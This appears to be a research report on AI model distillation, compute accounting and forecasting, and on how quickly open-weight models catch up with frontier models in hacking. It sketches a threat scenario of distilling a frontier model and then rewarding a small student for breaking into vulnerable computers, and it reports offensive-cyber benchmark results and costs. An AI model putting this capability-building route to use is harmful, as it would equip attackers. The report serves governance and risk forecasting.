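Some developers combine both signals in a single stage. In MiMo-V2-Flash, the training signal for each token is by default

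$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(x_t)} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The first term is zero once the student gives a token the same probability as the teacher. The second, with weight α, still rewards correct answers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in the later MiMo-V2.5 as a way to keep any one teacher from limiting how good the student can become. *Motif 3* (2026), by contrast, reports that the model's developers left out rewards for correct answers, so the student learned only from its seven teachers.

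Reinforcement learning clearly improves small students, but often not enough to match the teacher. *R^3* (2026) started with DeepSeek-R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and raised its average on five mathematics tests from 47.8 to 60.6 percent. That was still below the 63.6 percent of R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which is well behind R1. In *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025), further worked examples and reinforcement learning raised the score of R1's 14-billion-parameter student on the MATH-500 test from 86.4 to 91.2 percent. DeepSeek reported 97.3 percent for R1. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved a 24-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a larger teacher's reasoning.

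A stronger example is VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it beat DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 and that its developers spent under $8,000 training it, first on worked examples chosen for variety and then with reinforcement learning. That figure presumably excludes the main training of the model they started from. R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters, scored 70.0 percent on the test, according to figures quoted in *Magistral*. But R1 was by then about ten months old, and VibeThinker was not the best model at contest mathematics, since MiMo-V2-Flash scored 94.1 percent on the same test soon afterwards.

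Distillation followed by reinforcement learning is the most plausible way for a small training run to produce the first AI system with a dangerous capability. A developer could train a small student model on a frontier model's answers about software security, then reward it for breaking into thousands of deliberately vulnerable computers. The student might become better at breaking in than its teacher.

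The teacher's owner could give the larger model the same practice, with more compute and a better starting point, and would normally stay ahead. But if the leading developers deliberately avoid training their models in offensive skills, a small developer without such scruples could be the first to produce a model with those skills.

Testing the teacher would still give some warning. Reinforcement learning works best when the student already succeeds occasionally, so its teacher probably does too. If a frontier model completes an attack in a few percent of attempts, that suggests a student with more practice could soon complete it regularly. Measuring training compute alone wouldn't provide this warning.

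### Amplification and distillation in turn

An amplified model, one given more compute when it runs, can teach an unamplified copy of itself. The copy improves, amplifying it makes it better still, and the process can repeat without an outside teacher.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) traces the idea to three sources in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed it as expert iteration, in which a search program acts as the expert and a neural network as the apprentice. Paul Christiano proposed it as an approach to AI safety in which the amplified system can be a person who consults many copies of the current model. The third source was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go.

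AlphaGo Zero began with a network whose parameters were random. For any position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. The program used these estimates to guide a search through possible moves and replies, calling the network thousands of times to choose each move. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search ranked highest and the winner of each game, then repeated the cycle with the improved network.

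After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to nil. After 40 days, its estimated Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier program and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, so under the standard Elo formula it would take about 2 percent of the points against the earlier program. Distillation had made the network as strong as a professional, but it still needed search to play better than any previous player or program. DeepMind's AlphaZero later applied the same approach to chess and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed Stockfish, the leading chess program.

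For language models, Ord suggests starting with a model such as GPT-4o and amplifying it with long reasoning. A developer would then train the next model to give the final answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Each cycle could take much less time than the wait between large pretraining runs. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much compute to answer improves a model about as much as five times as much pretraining compute. Letting a model reason 100 times as long would then match about 25 times as much pretraining, and the developer would try to build some of that gain into the next model through distillation.

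He says it is not at all clear that this would work. Progress could stop early, each new model might need many more parameters, each cycle might take too long, or too many cycles might be needed. It might also work only in mathematics and programming.

Ma and colleagues ran a modest test of this cycle with Xiaomi's method, using reinforcement learning in place of search. They trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from their finished student, then distilled those specialists in turn. The student had covered 94 percent of the distance to the original specialists, and the extra round raised that to 99 percent. The new specialists were only 3 percent beyond the old ones. The cycle worked but showed no sign of rapid growth, though one extra round can't show what hundreds would do.

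### Compute that the final run doesn't show

In this cycle, most of the compute can go into writing the training data. Suppose a model has N parameters and the developer trains a copy of the same size. If the model writes r tokens for each token that the copy trains on once, the usual estimates of 2N operations to write a token and 6N to train on one give

$$\frac{\text{generation compute}}{\text{training compute}} = \frac{2N \times r}{6N} = \frac{r}{3}$$

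Generation takes more compute than training when the model writes more than three tokens for each one the developer keeps. Developers who sample many attempts and discard most of them far exceed that ratio.

A developer might give a model with 30 billion parameters 10 million problems. The model makes 64 attempts at each problem and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per attempt. The developer keeps the best attempt for each problem and cuts it down to a final answer of 1,000 tokens.

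| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, one round | 6.4 × 10¹² | 3.84 × 10²³ |
| Training, one round | 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Five rounds of both | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 1.93 × 10²⁴ |

In each round, generation takes 213 times as much compute as training. After five rounds, the final training run accounts for less than a thousandth of the compute spent since the base model. Someone who counted only that run would attribute the advance to 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and miss the repeated search and selection that produced it. Lineage compute would also include the generation and the earlier training runs.

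The ratio depends on what the developer keeps. If the copy trained on the whole best attempt, including its reasoning, r would be 64 and generation would take only 21 times as much compute as training. Wani and colleagues' figures for distillation from R1 give a similar ratio, about 28.

This computation is also harder to detect than a training run of the same size. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, could complete all five rounds in about 56 days. They wouldn't have to be in one place, because the attempts are independent. Ord notes that running a model is much easier to spread across locations than training one. Observers could notice the activity by tracking total chip use, but not by looking only for large training runs.

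Alternating amplification and distillation could therefore produce a surprise, since each new model can surpass all earlier ones. If the method worked well in language models, the companies with the most compute would still be the most likely to benefit first, and their total spending would be large, but outsiders might know little about it. Ord warns that a company could greatly increase the intelligence of its best internal models without anyone outside knowing, and he recommends requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones.

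### What a surprise would require

For distillation to produce a first crossing that takes everyone by surprise, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The student exceeds every teacher in the dangerous skill, even when the teachers run at their best settings or work together.
2. The student's own training run is small.
3. Nobody tests the student for the skill, because it is small.

None of these experiments meets all three conditions. The chess models surpassed every player in their training data after small training runs, but they were weaker than Stockfish at its lowest level, and chess is harmless. GPT-4 surpassed its weak teacher because it came from one of the largest training runs of its time. MiMo-V2-Flash, also a large model, slightly surpassed several of its specialist teachers. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every existing Go player without a teacher, but a leading laboratory developed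 it, tested it and published the results.

VibeThinker comes closest. It is tiny and was cheap to make, yet it beat a much larger reasoning model. But it did so in contest mathematics, a skill its developers tested and one at which other models were already better. A similar result in cyberattacks would be far more serious, especially if the student beat every frontier model as well as its own teacher.

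The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists, because a small model's cyberattack skills go unrecorded if nobody tests for them. To look for a case, testers would have to choose which students to test by criteria other than size. The most likely candidates learned from a teacher that could occasionally do the dangerous task, then practised on problems whose solutions could be checked automatically. Testers could give such a student and its teacher the same attacks, with safeguards off and the same number of attempts, and see whether the student completed any that the teacher could not.

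## How distilled models distort forecasts made from training compute

A forecaster can estimate how large a training run a dangerous capability needs by plotting existing models' test scores against their training compute and extending the trend. A distilled student can distort this estimate, even if the first dangerous system comes from a very large run, because people usually quote only the compute for the student's own training run, leaving out its teacher's.

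### One student on the chart

Suppose three models trained without teachers score 40, 50 and 60 on a test of hacking skill. They took 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the test's designers consider a model dangerous at 70. Each tenfold increase in compute has added ten points, so the trend is

$$S = 40 + 10\,(\log_{10} C - 24)$$

where S is the score and C the training compute. The line reaches 70 at 10²⁷ FLOP.

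A company then uses the model that scored 50 to train a student, which scores 45 after an own run of 10²³ FLOP. The forecaster might add the student to the chart like any other model and fit a new line by least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The old trend gives a score of only 30 at 10²³ FLOP, so the student sits 15 points above it at the far left of the chart. That end of the line rises, and the slope falls from 10 points per tenfold increase in compute to 5.5:

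$$S = 48.75 + 5.5\,(\log_{10} C - 24.5)$$

The new line reaches 70 at about 10²⁸·⁴ FLOP, 23 times the original estimate. A forecaster who relied on it would warn too late, because a directly trained model would become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP. Three such students would raise the estimate to about 10²⁹·¹ FLOP.

A forecaster could make the opposite mistake by assuming that all training now needs as little compute as the student's did. A directly trained model needs about 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP to score 45, about 32 times more than the student used. If better methods had reduced the compute needed for all training by that factor, a score of 70 would take only 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP. The largest existing run already exceeds that, so the forecaster would wrongly warn that a dangerous system could appear at any moment. The student needed so little compute because a model that scored 50 already existed to teach it, and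 no model that scores 70 exists yet.

Plotting the student at its lineage compute removes most of the error. Training the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP, the student's own run adds 1 percent, and generating the teacher's outputs adds a little more. With the student at about 10²⁵ FLOP, the fitted line reaches a score of 70 at about 10²⁷·¹ FLOP. Some error remains because the student scored five points lower than its teacher, which puts it slightly below the original trend.

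The table converts these answers into waiting times, assuming that the largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, that the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and that methods otherwise stay the same. The growth rate is the midpoint of the four- to fivefold range that Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) gives for pretraining.

| Treatment of the student | Compute needed to score 70 (FLOP) | Wait for a run of that size |
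|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10²⁷ | 18 months |
| Entered at its own-run compute | 10²⁸·⁴ | 43 months |
| Taken as proof that all training is 32 times cheaper | 10²⁵·⁵ | None |
| Entered at its lineage compute | 10²⁷·¹ | 21 months |

The simplest remedy is to leave out distilled models, if the forecaster knows which ones they are. Another is to fit the trend only to models that set a new high score when they came out, which excludes most small distilled models. This second remedy doesn't help if the record-setting models themselves learned from other models.

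### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The false alarm comes from confusing two kinds of improvement. Frontier progress means that better methods raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress means that it takes less compute to match an existing capability. A more efficient network design can contribute to both, but distilling an existing model contributes directly only to catch-up.

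Researchers often account for better methods by using effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out in a 2026 newsletter that this measure doesn't work for distilled models. If the largest run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its results with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer get a more capable model by using another 10²⁵ FLOP.

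DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance while using about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. This reduction in compute was possible only because BERT already existed.

In the invented example, distillation reduces the training compute needed to score up to about 50, but not the compute needed to score 70. The limit is approximate because students sometimes score slightly higher than their teachers. To find out whether training in general now takes less compute, a forecaster can look at new models trained without teachers. If one of them scored 60 with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the forecaster should move the warning to an earlier date.

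### A threefold saving each year in pretraining

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Distillation was not the reason for this decline.

For language models, the best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of text, Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year:

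$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D its number of training tokens, Y its publication year and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b measure how fast methods improve, and the other constants describe how loss falls with size and data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of close to three each year.

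This figure covers only pretraining, not later training in reasoning, and it measures how well models predict text rather than how well they perform tasks. It therefore captures little of what a student model gains from a teacher's worked answers and probably understates catch-up on practical skills.

Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In their experiments, it needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent yearly improvement may therefore come from using the same design in larger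 and larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the improvement would stop. However, the experiments were small, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

### Estimates with and without distilled models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measured progress on tasks instead of text prediction. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then related each model's capability to its training compute:

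$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + b$$

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the members share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. This gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

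$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. The plausible range, from 1 to 50, is very wide because the three Llama families imply different values of k.

The main estimate excludes distilled models because it is meant to relate capability to the compute used in the final training run. Including them gave a rate of about fivefold. The calculation follows the most capable models at each date, and most distilled models are cheaper, weaker versions of those, so this result doesn't show that distillation saves little compute. Adding the distilled models also brought in a fourth model family, Qwen2.5, which changed the estimate of k.

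Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, and the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests.

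For each of several scores on the index, he picked out every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model had used. He fitted a line to those models' compute against their release dates to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score was falling. For a score of 30, five models set successive lows between December 2024 and September 2025, and the fitted decline was 17-fold a year. The median across all the scores was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, he expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the decline would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

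Scher deliberately included distilled models. He saw no principled reason to exclude their compute savings, since developers trying to match an existing capability will normally use existing models to help them. He also noted that public information often doesn't show which models are distilled. The resulting rate is suitable for forecasting when a model trained with less compute will match today's best models, but not for forecasting when a model will first reach a capability, because some of the savings depend on a teacher model that already has it.

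One of Scher's checks illustrates the problem. He compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model performed better and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold reduction in own-run compute. But the Qwen3 technical report lists it among Alibaba's distilled students, and their teachers included Qwen3-32B, which took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that teacher included, the newer model's lineage compute is at least 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about a tenth less than the older model's.

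Distillation doesn't account for the whole elevenfold saving, because the two models already had similar scores after pretraining, before the newer one was distilled from its teacher. Other improvements clearly helped, though the newer model's pretraining data also included text generated by earlier Qwen models.

### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, disputed Scher's method. He argued that the high rates came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily match those two with much less compute. Catching up with more efficient companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, might be slower, so Shah wanted separate estimates.

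Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The weighted average fell from about 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about how much the two models mattered, but noted that the average was still sensitive to a single model.

Scher's doubts about reliability are harder to dismiss. Even when he used only the most trustworthy compute estimates, the estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score ranged from 1.15-fold at one score to more than 19,000-fold at another. Because the results vary so much between neighbouring scores, the method can support only a rough conclusion.

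Shah also gave three reasons to think the estimates are too high. Developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests. Test questions leak into training data over time. And newer models often reason at length before answering, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by extra compute when the model runs. But he thought threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up, because the pretraining estimate leaves out distillation and later stages of training.

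Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model that scores 65 would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold.

### Which rate to use

In his 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed these studies and gave a best guess of a tenfold saving each year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate covers all stages of training but doesn't separate frontier progress from catch-up, and the studies behind it differ in how they treat distilled models.

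Ho is suspicious of a tenfold yearly saving in training compute. Almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so that rate would imply roughly a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks better data explain much of the gain, including data written by larger models whose training compute nobody counts. He isn't sure this explanation is enough, because studies that try to exclude distilled models also find fast progress.

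A forecaster can see what is at stake by adding progress in methods to the waiting times. If the largest runs grow by a factor G each year and the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls by a factor s, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log(C_{\text{needed}}/C_{\text{largest}})}{\log(G \times s)}$$

Here C_needed is the compute the capability would take with today's methods, and C_largest is the compute of the largest run so far. In the invented example, C_needed is ten times C_largest, and G is 4.5. The wait is then about 11 months if s is 3, eight months if s is 6, and five months if s is 60. A forecaster who uses MIRI's highest figure would therefore expect danger in less than half the time that the pretraining figure implies.

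A forecast of the first crossing should set s to the rate of frontier progress. None of these studies measures that rate cleanly. The sixfold figure from *A Rosetta Stone* comes closest because it is based on the best models' performance on tasks, with an attempt to exclude distilled models. It is uncertain enough that forecasters should use a range of rates.

### Falling prices for running a model

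The price of using AI models can mislead a forecaster in the same way. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes discusses an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls to about a third each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. He thinks distillation is the main reason. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which can do work that used to need a larger, more expensive model.

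A commenter objected that distillation should cut costs only once. Small models should improve suddenly when developers start to distil them, then only as fast as their teachers, which keeps the gap constant. Byrnes replied that costs can keep falling even if the gap is constant. For example, a developer might need a student with 100 billion parameters to reach some level of quality with an old teacher, but only 40 billion with a better one. The smaller student is cheaper to run, although the method of distillation hasn't changed. The commenter largely accepted this.

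Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis, without experimental evidence of how much of the price fall comes from distillation. If he is right, lower prices depend on continued large training runs, because the teacher models have to keep improving. A threefold fall in the price of using an earlier frontier capability would then be little help in estimating the cost of training the first system with a more advanced one.

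Training can also become much cheaper without a comparable fall in costs at the frontier. Byrnes notes that nanochat, a small model-building project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He roughly guesses that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient hardware use and 8 from better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, whereas nanochat used carefully selected educational text.

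### Frontier models that learn from other models

The largest models in the example were not distilled. Real frontier models often learn from other models, so leaving out small distilled models doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Rosetta Stone* notes that most recent models were probably trained partly on AI-written text, and that outsiders don't know how much. OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model when it came out, yet Ho, Denain and colleagues think OpenAI may have distilled it in part from GPT-4.5. If so, their main estimate includes a distilled model by accident.

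The compute involved can be substantial. According to Epoch AI, using GPT-4o to generate artificial text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4, though phi-4 used an unusually large share of such text. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to create practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. Other developers use models to judge and filter training data, or to grade answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's compute estimates leave out the generation of artificial data, and both *A Rosetta Stone* and MIRI rely on estimates of this kind.

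The size of the distortion depends on how much compute the teacher took to train. Suppose the model that scored 60 was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on data from the earlier model that scored 50, which took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose also that generating the data took a quarter as much compute as the new model's own run. Adding the three amounts gives a lineage compute of 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using that figure moves the forecast from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁷·² FLOP. The change is modest because an older teacher usually took much less compute to train than the new model.

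Now suppose the model had instead learned from a private teacher that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its lineage compute would be at least 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the forecast would rise from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁷·⁷ FLOP, a difference of about a year at the growth rate assumed earlier. The higher figure is for lineage compute, so the next model's own training run could be smaller. If its teacher again took twice as much compute as that run, the run would need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

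Distillation distorts the forecast when the amount of help models receive from their teachers changes. If all three models on the chart had lineage compute three times that of their own runs, the line would move sideways, but the forecast for the next model's own run would still be 10²⁷. The trend is misleading when older models had little help and newer ones have a lot, or when a developer starts using a much stronger private teacher. Both are plausible now because the use of AI-written training data has grown quickly.

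Lineage compute also has limits as a measure, because a FLOP spent on a teacher isn't worth the same as a FLOP spent on the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's loss depends on how good its teacher is, regardless of how much compute the teacher took. A wasteful teacher would therefore raise the student's lineage compute without making the student any better. Lineage compute is useful as an upper figure, with own-run compute as the lower one, but it doesn't show how much each part of the total contributed.

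### What developers would need to disclose

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers count all the compute that goes into a model, including the compute used to train its teacher, and give an itemised account that others can audit. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of the R1 model that helped to teach it.

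A forecaster would need four things for each major model:

- the compute of its own training, divided into pretraining and later stages
- the name and training compute of each teacher, including teachers the developer never released
- the amount of text or grading the teachers supplied, including discarded attempts, and the compute this took
- the scores of the model and its teachers on the same tests of dangerous capabilities

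The first three items would let the forecaster calculate lineage compute and separate directly trained models from students. The scores of unreleased teachers matter because such a teacher may be the most capable model on the chart. A developer could give sensitive details to a government in confidence, as long as the government used them in its forecasts.

The account should list each training run as well as the total, so that forecasters can count each run only once. DeepSeek built both R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model, V3-Base, so adding R1's full lineage compute to V3's would count V3-Base's training compute twice.

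Casper and colleagues would exempt open models that a developer obtains free from someone else, because their history is often hard to trace and everyone can use them anyway. This is a reasonable rule for what a developer must account for, but a forecast should include the teacher's compute. If a company distils an open teacher that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and reports only its own 10²³, forecasters will plot the student at about a hundredth of the compute used to produce it. To prevent this, the company need only name the teacher, since others can estimate the teacher's compute.

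When the teacher is another company's closed model, the student's developer may know how many answers it bought but not how much compute was used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates in such cases, though the teacher's owner could supply a better figure. Neither approach works when a company distils a model without permission and hides it. Some developers may not even know that they trained their models on another model's output, as with the text from OpenAI's models in V3-Base's training data.

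If developers don't disclose which models were distilled, removing every small model with a surprisingly high score as a presumed student would also remove any evidence of a new method that needs little compute. Such a method is the discovery most likely to make the forecast date too late. It is safer to make one forecast with the unexplained model and one without it, then check whether someone can reproduce its score without a teacher. If they can, the first dangerous system may need much less compute than the old trend implies.

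## How quickly distillation spreads a capability

Distillation may not change when the first dangerous system appears, but it should shorten the lag before other developers, and eventually criminals, have the same capability. Several groups have measured that lag, most by comparing the best closed models with open-weight ones, because almost anyone can afford to use an open-weight model. A criminal group that downloads one pays to run it but not to train it.

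### Measured lags

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests and finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. In May 2026, it reported an average of four months for the year so far, with open models about 8 points behind.

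A single comparison is much less certain than the average. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so it could have been level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older, or nearly level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later.

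The four-month figure also measures only how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A follower that improved at that pace would need about eight months to reach the leaders' current level.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking, which is closer to a dangerous capability than anything in a general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four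 months.

AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Overall, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it had found for open models from January to September 2025.

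Later measurements don't settle whether the lag is still shrinking. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, puts it at six to seven months on a separate cyber index in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the top open model. The tests differ from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't mean the lag grew over the summer. According to a newsletter summary on the website 4o4-ai, a study that rated tasks by how long they take human professionals found that an earlier model, GLM-5, lagged by 5.7 months.

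A test from November 2026 suggests a narrower gap. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of hacking tasks on simulated company networks built by the testing firm Vals. Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81 percent. Vals had the models carry out multi-step instructions, which may be easier than finding a way in without guidance. The article gives no estimate of the lag in months.

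Capabilities take longer to reach small computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

| Date of finding | Source | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models for consumer graphics cards, general ability | A year or less |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open models, general index | 3 months |
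| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models, general index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open models, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open models, long attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

### Why a dangerous skill may take longer to spread

A lag in test scores may understate the lag in real hazardous skill. Developers tune their models to do well on familiar tests, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to this and perform worse in general. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often fall behind on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

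The most dangerous skills may also lag further behind the frontier than a general index suggests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skill that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it "significantly below" the newest frontier models in hacking, although its general scores were strong.

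The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes one test that measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent. The American models reached the most serious level, which gives an attacker full control of the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

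On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a one in ten chance and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

An attacker with a cheap model and many targets might accept those odds. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was much less capable. The Last Ones has no defenders, but on a real network, early failures might alert them.

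The measured lags also start late, because they run from a closed model's release instead of from F. If a company holds a model back for three months, the true lag is three months longer.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably slightly underrated them and overstated the lag. Its results cover only hacking, and it warns against applying them to other capabilities. The lag of four to seven months is therefore poor evidence of how quickly biological weapons capabilities would spread.

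### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

Followers can come close to the leaders with much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's own training run took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5's took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly eleven times as much, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

Distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, is only one way a developer with a tenth of their compute might keep up. In its April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI also considers whether such a developer could invent better methods or work out the leaders' methods. Working out the leaders' methods can be fast even when little information is public. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning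 model with their own within months.

The newsletter's evidence on distillation points to a saving in compute of several times for broad ability:

- DeepSeek-R1's students matched ordinary models on a science test with several times less pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test with savings of several orders of magnitude.
- Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements also contributed, so this is an upper limit for distillation.
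- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

These measurements concern different quantities (compute, data and model size), and Epoch AI describes the evidence as patchy. It doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute across all skills, but it expects distillation to save much more compute for a developer who wants only a few narrow ones. That exception matters because a criminal group doesn't need a model that is good at everything.

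A saving in compute translates roughly into a saving in time. Suppose the compute needed to match a fixed level of ability falls by a factor s each year, and the follower's budget stays the same. A saving by a factor m then brings the follower's success forward by

$$\frac{\log m}{\log s} \text{ years}$$

With m at 4 and s at 10, the gain is 0.6 years, or about seven months, so a developer that would have trailed by 12 months would trail by about five. If the developer's budget also grew 4.5-fold a year, the same saving would shorten the lag by only about four months, because compute would be less of an obstacle. The tenfold rate may already include some distillation, so these figures show only the rough size of the effect.

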